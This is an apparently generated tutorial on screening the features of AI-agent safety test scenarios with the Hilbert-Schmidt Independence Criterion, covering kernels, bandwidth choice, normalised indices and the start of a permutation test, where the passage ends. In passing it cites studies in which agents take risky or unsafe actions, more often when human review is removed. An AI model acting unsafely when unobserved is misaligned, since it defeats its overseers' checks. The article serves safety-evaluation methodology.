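# Screening a model's input features for influence on unsafe outputs with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC)

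## What it means to screen a model's input features

Screening sorts a model's inputs into those that show an influence on its output and those that do not. It is part of sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's output traces back to its inputs. Engineers use it on simulators that can take an hour or more per run, such as those that model nuclear reactor accidents. One tool they use is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. People who test AI systems for safety face a similar screening problem.

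Suppose a model sometimes produces unsafe outputs. A tester can describe each input by dozens of features, such as the prompt's length, its language, or whether the instructions give the model a goal. The tester has to find out which features influence whether the output is unsafe, and each run (one input and its output) costs money.

Unsafe behaviour clusters in particular situations. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 language-model agents on a common set of scenarios, and the riskiest tenth of the scenarios produced about 37% of all risky actions. Changing a single feature can make a safe case unsafe. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act in risky situations, removing human oversight from the scenario made 45 of 86 safe cases unsafe, while changing the scale of the risk did so in only 14 of 78.

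There are too many combinations of features to test them all. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features with two to eight values each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. It collected 628,653 runs, a very large number for the field, but they were spread over 23 models and 11 test environments, or roughly 2,500 runs for each pair of model and environment. A screening method therefore has to work from a small sample of the possible combinations.

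### The model as a function

The usual notation treats the model as a function that nobody looks inside:

$$Y = f(X_1, \ldots, X_d, \varepsilon)$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_d$ are the features, $Y$ is the output or a score for it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. De Lozzo and Marrel (2014), in *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis*, omit the noise because an ordinary simulator always returns the same output for the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so $\varepsilon$ must represent that randomness. Iooss and Marrel (2017), in *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments*, handle random simulators the same way, with an extra input controlled by a random seed.

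A model's outputs can vary widely between repeats of the same test. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran each of 50 scenarios five times in *Bloom*, an Anthropic tool that generates behavioural tests. Scenarios that nearly always or nearly never elicited the behaviour gave stable scores, while those in between could score differently from one run to the next. Part of that variation comes from the simulated user, whose messages also vary between runs. If a tester changes one feature and the output changes, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

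The tester must also choose a distribution from which to draw the features' values, and the result depends on that choice. According to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017), a good method's results should reflect both the range of each input and the shape of its distribution. For example, a task's deadline may well affect what an agent does if it varies between one hour and three days, but may not if it varies between 24 and 30 hours. If the deadline never varies, no method can detect its influence. The deadline's measured influence also depends on how the tester draws the other features. Järviniemi and colleagues drew their 12 features at random and independently of one another, but in environments that they had adjusted until unsafe behaviour showed up, since their first versions typically produced none. They warn that the results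 may not carry over to more natural settings.

Suppose an office-assistant agent reads an employee's email, drafts replies and can send messages on its own. The tester describes each scenario by 20 features: whether the agent has a stated goal, the deadline in hours, the language of the emails, a paragraph of persona text that tells the agent what sort of assistant it is, whether a human reviews its actions, the length of the prompt, and 14 others. For every run, the tester draws all 20 values at random, each independently of the rest. The budget allows 500 runs. A judge, which is another language model, reads what the agent did and scores the harm from 0 to 10. The unsafe event is a score of 7 or more.

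That cut-off matches the one used by Gupta and colleagues, who count a run as showing the behaviour when it scores at least 7 out of 10. Their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. It agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale, so runs with middling scores will sometimes be misclassified.

The closest real counterpart to the invented test is the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, which also used email and office assistants, randomised features and language-model judges. They analysed the data with logistic regression and assumed that each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of bad behaviour. An HSIC test does not require this assumption, but it only provides evidence that a feature matters, not an estimate of the size or direction of its effect.

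### Screening and ranking

Screening determines whether each feature influences the output, while ranking orders the features by how much they influence it. A tester who has screened 20 features down to five can hold the other 15 at fixed values and use the remaining runs to study the five, which Saltelli and colleagues call factor fixing. A tester who wants to know which feature to study or control first needs a ranking, which they call factor prioritisation.

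Ranking features is harder than screening them because it needs a common scale for features of different kinds. Järviniemi and colleagues had this problem with their own importance score, which is naturally higher for a feature with eight values, such as the date, than for a yes-or-no feature. Sarazin (2024), in *Towards more interpretable kernel-based sensitivity analysis*, also judges HSIC excellent for screening but poor for ranking, because its values for the different inputs do not add up to one, have no universal upper bound, and can change scale from one input to the next. Practitioners still rank with it. *The ICSCREAM methodology* (2020), written for nuclear safety studies, orders the inputs by the p-values of their HSIC tests and treats each p-value as a margin from independence.

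### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test checks whether the data contradict a null hypothesis, which is a claim that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis is that a feature does nothing, which can mean two things.

The *marginal null* is the hypothesis that the feature $X_k$, taken alone, is statistically independent of the output $Y$. If it holds, the value of $X_k$ gives no information about $Y$. De Lozzo and Marrel test this hypothesis, as do most users of HSIC.

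The *no-influence null* is the stronger hypothesis that changing the feature never changes the distribution of the output, whatever the other features are. In symbols, for any two values $a$ and $b$ of $X_k$ and any setting $x_{-k}$ of the other features, $f(a, x_{-k}, \varepsilon)$ and $f(b, x_{-k}, \varepsilon)$ have the same distribution.

When the tester draws the features independently, the no-influence null implies the marginal null, because a feature that changes nothing in any setting also changes nothing on average over the settings. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the chance of an unsafe event in the office-assistant example depends on two features as follows.

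| | No human review | Human review | Average if half the runs have review | Average if 90% of runs have review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 10% | 2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| No goal stated | 2% | 10% | 6% | 9.2% |

With review in half the runs, the unsafe event happens 6% of the time whether or not the agent has a stated goal. The marginal null is therefore true for this event, and no test of it can be expected to identify the goal as influential, however many runs the tester uses. Yet the goal multiplies the risk by five when nobody reviews the agent's actions and divides it by five when somebody does. The last column shows again why the question must specify the input distribution. With review in 90% of runs, the stated goal has a clear marginal effect, even though the agent is the same.

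Exact cancellation like this is contrived, but partial cancellation is easier to imagine and can leave an effect too small to detect in 500 runs. Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, repeats a general warning from machine learning that any method that looks at one feature at a time will miss features related to the output only jointly with others.

When features are drawn independently, evidence against the marginal null is also evidence against the no-influence null, so a flagged feature deserves attention. Failing to find such evidence does not show that a feature is harmless. If the features are correlated, the first inference fails too, because a feature with no influence can be associated with the output through its correlation with a feature that has influence.

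### The errors a test can make

A test can wrongly flag a feature that has no effect or miss one that does. The *level* is the probability of flagging a feature when the null hypothesis is true for it. The tester chooses the level beforehand, usually 5% or 10% in HSIC screening. At 5%, a tester who screens 20 features with no effect will flag one on average.

*Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022) defines the *p-value* for HSIC as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. The test flags the feature when the p-value falls below the level. A p-value of 0.03 for the deadline means that, if the deadline were irrelevant, about 3% of repeated experiments would show an apparent link at least as strong as the observed one. It does not mean that the deadline has a 3% chance of being irrelevant.

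*Power* is the probability that the test flags a feature that does have an effect. The analyst can't set it directly, because it depends on the number of runs, the noise, and the size and form of the effect, and it can be very low. Sarazin tried the HSIC test on the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs that all affect the output, using 200 simulated samples of 50 runs each. The test flagged one input in 88% of the samples, another in 22% and the third in 7%, which is barely more often than a test at the 5% level flags an input with no effect. An analyst who took "not flagged" to mean "no influence" would usually have discarded two inputs that affect the output.

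These probabilities also depend on how the tester collects the runs. The standard theory assumes an *i.i.d. sample* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that the tester draws every run from the same distribution and independently of the others. The tester meets this assumption by drawing 20 fresh feature values for each of the 500 runs, but not by writing ten scenarios and running each 50 times.

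### Why simpler tools fall short

The most common approach is to change one feature at a time. The tester picks a baseline scenario, changes the deadline, puts it back, changes the language, and so on. Saltelli and colleagues point out that this is attractive because any change in the output must come from the feature that moved. With a noisy model, even that requires many repeats. But when there are many features, the runs cover very little of the input space. Saltelli and colleagues show this with a geometric argument that also appears in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If the input space is a cube with the baseline at its centre, the runs all stay inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, a quarter of one percent in ten, and about one part in forty million in twenty.

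The advantage of random runs is a little smaller than the numbers imply, since 500 of them also leave almost all of a 20-dimensional space unvisited. But random runs vary all the features together, so each comparison between short and long deadlines averages over many languages, personas and goals, and every run provides evidence about all 20 features. With one baseline, the result for the deadline holds only for that baseline. Repeating the procedure from many baselines helps, and engineers use a version of this called the Morris method. *AURA-Eval* takes a similar approach, changing one thing at a time across many scenarios.

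Correlation works on randomly drawn runs, but it detects only certain kinds of relation. The Pearson coefficient measures straight-line trends, and the rank-based Spearman coefficient measures trends that consistently rise or fall. The agent might do harm under very short deadlines because it rushes, and under very long ones because it takes on things nobody asked for. The two trends can then cancel and leave a correlation of zero. Correlation also requires values that can be ordered, and a paragraph of persona text has no natural order.

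Sobol indices, the standard tool of sensitivity analysis, divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of a feature, $S_k = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_k]) / \mathrm{Var}(Y)$, is the share of the variance that the feature explains by itself, and the total index adds the share from its combinations with other features. The classical pick-freeze scheme, described in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), estimates these indices by holding one feature fixed, redrawing all the others, running the model again and comparing the paired outputs. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), this takes $n(d+1)$ runs for the first-order indices of $d$ features, so 20 features with $n = 1{,}000$ would need 21,000 runs. The same work describes a newer rank-based estimator that gets all the first-order indices from a single sample of $n$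 runs, so the number of runs is now a problem mainly for total indices. But a first-order index of zero means only that the *average* output does not change with the feature. If a persona turns a steady harm score of 5 into an even mix of 2s and 8s, the average stays at 5 and the index is zero, but the unsafe event goes from never happening to happening in half the runs. Computing the index on the unsafe event itself would reveal this, because the probability of an event is an average. Chabridon, Ajenjo and colleagues (2024) write in *Application of HSIC-ANOVA indices to an industrial thermal-hydraulic case* that first-order indices work with small samples but cannot screen, total indices can screen but need more data, and HSIC can screen with small samples but does not rank well.

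Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in machine learning in 2005. Da Veiga proposed it for simulators in 2013, arguing that variance is too narrow a summary of an output. The following year, De Lozzo and Marrel developed a set of screening tests based on it. These methods have been tested mainly in nuclear safety. Iooss and Marrel applied HSIC to 27 uncertain inputs of a simulated loss-of-coolant accident, and *The ICSCREAM methodology* applied it to about a hundred inputs. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) extended HSIC indices to correlated inputs, and *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) addressed numerical errors that appear when there are many inputs.

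HSIC's origin in machine learning is useful for testing language models because HSIC needs only a function that measures how similar two values are. Such functions exist for categories and texts as well as numbers, so a tester can analyze the persona text in the same way as the deadline.

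## How HSIC measures dependence

HSIC measures how far the joint distribution of a feature and an output lies from the distribution they would have if they were independent. It uses similarity functions called *kernels*.

### Kernels and the distance between distributions

For a number such as the deadline, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

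The similarity of two deadlines equals 1 when they are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how fast it falls. With a bandwidth of 12 hours, deadlines of 24 and 26 hours have a similarity of 0.99, while deadlines of 24 and 48 hours have a similarity of 0.14.

Not every similarity score is a kernel. According to Edelmann and Goeman (2022), in *A Regression Perspective on Generalized Distance Covariance and the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion*, a kernel must be symmetric and positive definite. Positive definite means that, for any values $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ and any weights $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, positive or negative,

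$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, k(z_i, z_j) \geq 0.$$

For the kernels in this section, this condition implies that there is a list of numerical transformations $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, possibly infinite, such that $k(x, x')$ is the sum of the products $\varphi_l(x)\varphi_l(x')$. The calculations use only the kernel, so an infinite list requires no extra computation.

A kernel can also represent a whole distribution. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) defines the *kernel mean embedding* of a distribution $P$ as its average kernel function:

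$$\mu_P(t) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\left[k(X, t)\right]$$

At each point $t$, this function gives the average similarity between $t$ and a value drawn from $P$. For deadlines and a Gaussian kernel, it is a smooth curve that is high where deadlines are common. For a categorical variable and a kernel that equals 1 when two values match and 0 otherwise, it is the list of the categories' probabilities.

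The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between two distributions is the distance between their embeddings. Its square needs only averages of the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Z)] + \mathbb{E}[k(Z, Z')]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula compares the average similarity of two values from the same distribution with the average similarity of one value from each. If the distributions are the same, these averages cancel and the MMD is zero.

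Suppose a persona text changes a steady harm score of 5 into an even mix of 2s and 8s. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 3, the average similarity between two scores is 1 when both come from the steady distribution, 0.57 when both come from the mixed distribution, and 0.61 when one comes from each. The squared MMD is therefore $1 - 2 \times 0.61 + 0.57$, or about 0.35. With the linear kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$, the squared MMD is $25 - 50 + 25 = 0$, because that kernel's embedding depends only on the mean, which is 5 for both distributions.

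### The HSIC formula

HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of the feature $X$ and the output $Y$ and the product of their marginal distributions. A sample from the product of the marginals pairs the feature value from one run with the output from another, independent run. The MMD is computed with the kernel $k(X, X')\,\ell(Y, Y')$, where $k$ measures the similarity of two feature values and $\ell$ the similarity of two outputs. This product is high only if the two runs are alike in both respects.

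Expanding the square gives the formula that Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian Distance Covariance*, derive:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\,\ell(Y,Y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,X') \mid X]\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,Y') \mid Y]\,\big]$$

where $(X', Y')$ is a second run, independent of $(X, Y)$. The expectation of $k\ell$ is large when runs with similar deadlines also tend to have similar outputs. The product of the two separate averages is the value that this expectation would take under independence. The expectation with the factor of 2 corrects for typical runs. A run with a common deadline and a common output resembles many others on both counts, even if the deadline has no effect. When $X$ and $Y$ are independent, all three expressions equal $\mathbb{E}[k]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]$, and the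 total is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ times that amount.

### Estimating HSIC from a sample of runs

The standard estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

- $K$ is an $n \times n$ table of similarities between the runs' feature values. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $k(x_i, x_j)$.
- $L$ is the same kind of table for the outputs, with entries $\ell(y_i, y_j)$.
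- $H$ is the centring matrix, with $1 - 1/n$ on the diagonal and $-1/n$ everywhere else. Multiplying $K$ by $H$ on both sides subtracts each row's average and each column's average and adds back the overall average.

An entry of the centred table $HKH$ is positive when two runs are more alike than expected from their typical similarity to other runs. The trace multiplies the centred feature table by the output table, entry by entry, and sums the products. Edelmann and Goeman point out that only one of the two tables needs to be centred.

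With 500 runs, each table has 250,000 entries. The tester computes $L$ once and a new $K$ for each of the 20 features, without running the model again. Sarazin gives the amount of computation as proportional to $n^2$, which is negligible here compared with running a language-model agent 500 times.

This estimate is a *V-statistic*, meaning that it averages over all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. A run is always perfectly similar to itself in both feature and output, so these self-pairs push the estimate upwards. If the kernels give every value a similarity of 1 to itself, and the feature and output are independent, the estimate still averages about

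$$\frac{(1 - \bar{k})(1 - \bar{\ell})}{n}$$

where $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{\ell}$ are the average similarities of two independently drawn feature values and outputs. A small positive estimate is therefore no sign of dependence.

The alternative is a *U-statistic*, which leaves out the self-pairs. OpenTURNS's *Sensitivity analysis using Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC)*, the documentation of an open-source library for uncertainty analysis, gives it as

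$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{trace}(K^0L^0) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K^0\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L^0\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top K^0L^0\mathbf{1}\right]$$

where $K^0$ and $L^0$ are $K$ and $L$ with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Its average over repeated samples equals the true HSIC. But it is no longer the squared length of anything, so it can be negative, and when the true value is zero it often is. A negative value just means that the sample shows less association than chance usually produces. For a permutation test the choice matters little, because shuffling the outputs produces values with much the same bias as the original.

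### When zero means independence

If two variables are independent, HSIC is zero for any choice of kernels. A zero HSIC implies independence only for some kernels. With linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance, so it can miss the same relations that correlation misses, such as harm that occurs under very short and very long deadlines but not moderate ones.

A *characteristic* kernel gives every distribution a different mean embedding, so the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are the same. If the kernels on the feature and the output are both characteristic, an HSIC of zero means that the joint distribution equals the product of the marginals, which is the definition of independence.

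The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for numbers and vectors of any length. The kernel "1 if equal, else 0" is characteristic for a finite set of categories, because it embeds a distribution as the full list of its probabilities. Edelmann and Goeman note that the linear kernel is characteristic only for a variable with at most two values. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two vectors, Gretton and colleagues' criterion is that its Fourier spectrum must cover all frequencies. A kernel that lacks some frequencies can give the same embedding to two distributions that differ only at those frequencies.

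This guarantee applies to the true HSIC, which a tester would know only with unlimited runs. With 500 runs, some kinds of dependence are much easier to detect than others.

### HSIC as a sum of squared covariances

Which kinds are easier becomes clear from a second way to write HSIC. If $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ are the transformations behind the feature's kernel and $\psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$ those behind the output's kernel, then

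$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y) = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi_l(X), \psi_m(Y)\big)^2$$

HSIC applies every transformation to the feature and every transformation to the output, computes the covariance of each pair, and adds up the squares. This sum is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the cross-covariance operator, which collects all these covariances. HSIC is named after this norm.

For a Gaussian kernel on a single number, the transformations are powers of the number, damped so that they fade out far from zero:

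$$\varphi_l(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l!}}\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)^l e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad l = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

If harm is high at both the shortest and longest deadlines, its covariance with the deadline may be zero, but its covariance with the squared distance from the middle deadline is not, so the sum includes positive terms. Sarazin, Marrel and colleagues (2025) use this interpretation of HSIC as a sum to explain which patterns a kernel-based index captures in *Recent advances in the understanding and implementation of the HSIC-ANOVA decomposition*.

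Da Veiga tested HSIC on the Ishigami function, whose third input affects the output only by changing the size of a term that is as often positive as negative. The input's first-order Sobol index is therefore zero, but the input does change the spread of the output, and the HSIC index detected this from samples of 200 runs.

HSIC gives some covariances more weight than others. Edelmann and Goeman rewrite the estimate as a weighted sum of squared correlations, with the largest weights on the directions in which the transformed data vary most. A characteristic kernel on numbers has infinitely many directions, and no test can have good power against dependence along all of them. A Gaussian kernel gives the most weight to broad, smooth patterns, so HSIC would need many more runs to detect a risk that rose and fell many times across the range of deadlines than one that rose at the two ends.

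HSIC is closely related to *distance covariance*, which Gábor Székely and colleagues introduced in 2007. Distance covariance uses the same three-part formula with distances in place of similarities. Edelmann and Goeman show that it equals HSIC with the kernel

$$k(x, x') = \lVert x \rVert + \lVert x' \rVert - \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

and that every HSIC is, in turn, a generalised distance covariance. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to the distance $1 - k(x, x')$, which levels off at 1, so two prompts that differ by 50,000 words count as no further apart than two that differ by 10,000 if the bandwidth is 1,000. The ordinary distance has no such ceiling, but it also has no bandwidth to choose.

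Gretton and colleagues compared HSIC with distance covariance as independence tests on artificial variables that were dependent but uncorrelated, using samples of 128 to 2,048 points. HSIC matched or outperformed distance covariance in every experiment, and its advantage was clearest in small samples. Gretton co-invented HSIC, and the comparison covers only one family of test data, so it does not show which is better for a given screening problem.

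### An example with two yes-or-no variables

Suppose a tester runs the office assistant 400 times, half of them with a stated goal, and counts the unsafe events.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| No goal stated | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

A stated goal and an unsafe event occur together in 30 of 400 runs, a share of 0.075. Half of the runs have a stated goal and a tenth are unsafe, so independence would give a share of $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The difference is $\delta = 0.025$. Because the totals are fixed, each of the other three cells is also 0.025 above or below its expected share.

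With the kernel "1 if equal, else 0" on both variables, Edelmann and Goeman show that the estimate is the sum of these squared differences over the cells:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = 4\delta^2 = 4 \times 0.025^2 = 0.0025$$

The bias formula gives the estimate to expect from chance alone. Two random runs have the same goal with probability 0.5 and the same safety outcome with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If the variables were independent, the estimate would therefore average about $0.5 \times 0.18 / 400 = 0.000225$. The observed value is 11 times as large. The U-statistic for the same table is 0.0023, slightly lower because it doesn't have this bias. If the 40 unsafe events had split evenly between the goals, the V-statistic would be exactly 0 and the U-statistic would be −0.0002.

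The classical test for such a table uses the chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared difference by the share expected under independence. For a two-by-two table this simplifies to

$$\chi^2 = \frac{n\delta^2}{0.25 \times 0.09} = \frac{400 \times 0.000625}{0.0225} = 11.1$$

where 0.25 and 0.09 are the variances of the two yes-or-no variables. The p-value is about 0.0009. That the statistic is again about 11 is no coincidence. Both numbers are $\delta^2$ divided by the same measure of chance variation.

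Shuffling the outputs in a permutation test doesn't change the table's totals. Both statistics then depend only on $\delta^2$, so they rank the shuffled tables in the same order and give the same p-value. Using another kernel would not change the p-value, because it only multiplies HSIC by a constant when the feature and the output are both yes-or-no variables. HSIC therefore adds nothing to the classical test in this case. It is useful for continuous, categorical and text-valued variables, for which a two-by-two table would lose information.

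### Kernels for categories

For a feature with more than two categories, such as the language of the emails, HSIC and the chi-squared test differ. The chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by its expected share, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. HSIC with the kernel "1 if equal, else 0" omits this division. Edelmann and Goeman conclude that HSIC has more power than the chi-squared test when the dependence involves common categories and less when it involves rare ones. If only 2% of the runs use Finnish emails and the agent misbehaves only in Finnish, the chi-squared test is probably the better choice.

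Da Veiga and the OpenTURNS documentation describe another kernel for categories. It sets the similarity of two equal values to $1/n_z$ instead of 1, where $n_z$ is the number of runs in that category, so agreement on a rare category counts more. With this kernel on both variables, the HSIC estimate equals the chi-squared statistic divided by $n^3$. The chi-squared test is therefore an HSIC test with a particular kernel, and the choice of kernel determines which departures from independence are easiest to detect.

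Both kernels treat every pair of distinct categories as equally dissimilar. If the tester expects the agent to behave similarly in Spanish and Portuguese, they can use a kernel that gives that pair a similarity of, say, 0.5, as long as the full similarity matrix stays positive definite. HSIC then combines evidence from the two languages.

### The bandwidth for numbers

A Gaussian kernel needs a bandwidth, and according to OpenTURNS, no universal rule gives the best one. OpenTURNS uses the standard deviation of the sample, while Gretton and colleagues use the median distance between pairs of sample points. For evenly spread values the two are nearly equal, at 0.289 and 0.293 of the range respectively.

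The median distance and the standard deviation can give very different kernel bandwidths on the kind of data that safety tests produce. If 90% of runs have a harm score of 0, then 81% of pairs of runs have identical scores, so the median distance is zero and the kernel formula divides by zero. This happens whenever more than about 71% of the runs share one value. The standard deviation avoids that problem but is sensitive to extreme values. A few prompts of 100,000 words would raise it so much that the kernel would barely distinguish between prompts of ordinary length.

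A poorly chosen bandwidth can hide even a deterministic relation. Suppose the deadline is 2, 26 or 50 hours with equal probability, and the agent always causes an unsafe event at 2 and 50 hours but never at 26. The correlation between deadline and unsafe event is zero, although the deadline completely determines the event. The table shows how HSIC, computed from 60 runs, changes as the bandwidth of the deadline's kernel grows from one standard deviation (19.6 hours) to ten. The event's kernel is 1 if two runs have the same outcome and 0 otherwise.

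| Bandwidth | Similarity of 2 and 26 hours | True HSIC | Average estimate if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 hours | 0.47 | 0.057 | 0.0033 | 17 |
| 58.8 hours | 0.92 | 0.0018 | 0.00073 | 2.5 |
| 196 hours | 0.99 | 0.000016 | 0.000073 | 0.2 |

With a kernel bandwidth of 19.6 hours, the true HSIC is 17 times what chance would produce on average. At 196 hours, it is about a fifth of the chance average, and the relation can't be distinguished from noise. A Gaussian kernel this wide is nearly linear, so HSIC measures almost nothing but the straight-line trend, which is absent here. The kernel is still characteristic, so the true HSIC is above zero, but 60 runs are far too few to show it.

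Too narrow a bandwidth fails for a different reason. It does no harm with only three possible deadlines, because the kernel becomes 1 if two deadlines are equal and 0 otherwise. But suppose the deadlines vary continuously between 1 and 72 hours and the bandwidth is 0.001 hours, or 3.6 seconds. Of the 124,750 pairs among 500 runs, only about ten would have deadlines within three bandwidths of each other, so $K$ would have ones on the diagonal and values close to zero almost everywhere else. Shuffling the outputs among the deadlines would then barely change the estimate.

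The standard deviation is a reasonable starting bandwidth for a feature whose values the tester has spread evenly over a range. Some tests combine several bandwidths so that the result does not depend on one guess. Picking the bandwidth with the smallest p-value is invalid because it raises the probability of flagging a feature that has no effect.

### Kernels for texts

Kernels for text predate language models. Gretton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with string kernels, in which an HSIC test rejected independence between English passages and their French translations. The test required no dictionary, only evidence that English passages with similar strings tended to be paired with French passages with similar strings.

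A tester today would more likely use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then apply a Gaussian kernel to the vectors. The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic on these vectors, and *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* cites a proof that it is characteristic even on a broad class of infinite-dimensional spaces. However, an HSIC of zero then guarantees only that the output is independent of the persona's embedding. The output could still depend on information in the text that the embedding drops.

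Suppose some personas tell the agent to ask before sending a message and others tell it not to ask. If the embedding model gave both instructions the same vector, HSIC could not detect their effect, however many runs the tester made. More likely, the vectors would differ slightly, and the personas' topic and style would cause much larger differences. The effect would then lie along a direction with little variation, to which HSIC gives little weight. A tester who suspects that a particular instruction matters should record it as a separate yes-or-no feature.

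Da Veiga faced the same limit with simulators that output curves or maps, for which one can build a kernel from a simplified measure of the distance between two outputs. Da Veiga could not check whether such kernels detect every dependence, though one worked well in practice on a two-dimensional map. Using a language model's ratings of text similarity adds another problem, because the ratings are not guaranteed to be symmetric or positive definite. Without these properties, the HSIC formula no longer gives a squared distance.

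Long vectors also make estimation harder. The estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ at any vector length, but the tests in Gretton and colleagues' experiments still lost power when the variables had more dimensions. In high dimensions, most pairs of different texts can be about equally far apart, which causes the same problem as a narrow bandwidth.

A kernel on texts can also compare the agent's outputs without a judge. HSIC would then measure whether a feature changes anything about what the agent writes. The language of the emails, for example, would almost certainly show a strong influence because the agent replies in the same language, but that influence would not be evidence about safety. A harm score or a record of the unsafe event is usually a better output for screening.

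### The normalised index and ranking

The size of an HSIC value depends on the kernels and on how the variables are distributed, so 0.0025 is hard to interpret by itself. Da Veiga proposed a normalised version, modelled on the correlation coefficient:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X, X)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Y)}}$$

Normalized HSIC lies between 0 and 1. With characteristic kernels, it is zero only when the variables are independent. In the stated-goal example, it equals $0.0025 / 0.09 = 0.028$, which is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two yes-or-no variables.

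Many practitioners rank features by this index. Marrel and El Amri (2022) presented it as a way to order inputs by influence, and the documentation for Uranie, the French atomic energy commission (CEA)'s software platform, lists ranking among the main uses of such indices. By 2025, however, Sarazin and colleagues, including Marrel, recommended against such rankings because comparing HSIC indices with one another "is not mathematically rigorous".

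Normalising does not solve the problem because the denominator changes from one feature to the next. Suppose the emails come in eight equally common languages, and the agent is unsafe in 15% of runs in four of them and in 5% of runs in the other four. These are the same rates as with and without a stated goal, and each again applies to half of the runs, so the language predicts the risk exactly as well as the presence of a goal does. Yet with the kernel "1 if equal, else 0", the index is 0.010 for the language and 0.028 for the goal. Ranking by the index would put the goal well ahead, only because the language has more categories.

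*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* points out that any index whose normalisation depends on the input gives values that are not on a common scale. It adds that the index for two features together can be lower than for one of them alone, which could not happen if the index measured a share of the output's variation. The values also do not add up to one. For the Ishigami function, Sarazin obtained 0.19, 0.03 and 0.01 from 500 runs, although the three inputs determine the output completely.

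*Kernel-based sensitivity analysis for (excursion) sets* (2023) mentions another normalisation, which divides each feature's HSIC by the sum over all features. The shares add up to one, but the HSIC values are still on different scales, so the ranking has the same flaw. HSIC-ANOVA indices use specially constructed kernels to put the values on a common scale.

Edelmann and Goeman warn that the usual estimate of the normalised index is often severely biased. With a fixed number of runs, it can approach 1 as the number of dimensions of both variables grows, even when the variables are independent. They recommend building the index from U-statistics instead. The bias matters most for text embeddings, where it could give a persona with no influence a larger index than a deadline that does have influence.

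## Testing whether the measured dependence is real

In the example with 400 runs, the HSIC estimate for the stated goal was 0.0025, about 11 times the average estimate for a feature with no effect. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the tester also needs to know how much the estimate varies for such a feature.

Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, worked out this variation for large samples. If the feature and the output are independent, $n$ times the estimate behaves like a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables:

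$$n\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} \approx \sum_l \lambda_l z_l^2$$

For two yes-or-no variables, the sum has a single term. Its weight in the example is 0.09, so an irrelevant feature would give an estimate above 0.00086 in about 5% of experiments. The observed estimate of 0.0025 is nearly three times that threshold. For a deadline or a persona text, the sum has many terms, and their weights depend on the unknown distributions of the feature and the output, so no general table of thresholds can exist and the tester has to get the threshold from the data.

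### The permutation test

A permutation test imitates an irrelevant feature by breaking the link between feature and output. For one feature and $n$ runs, the steps are:

1. Compute the HSIC estimate from the runs as they are, and call it $T_0$.
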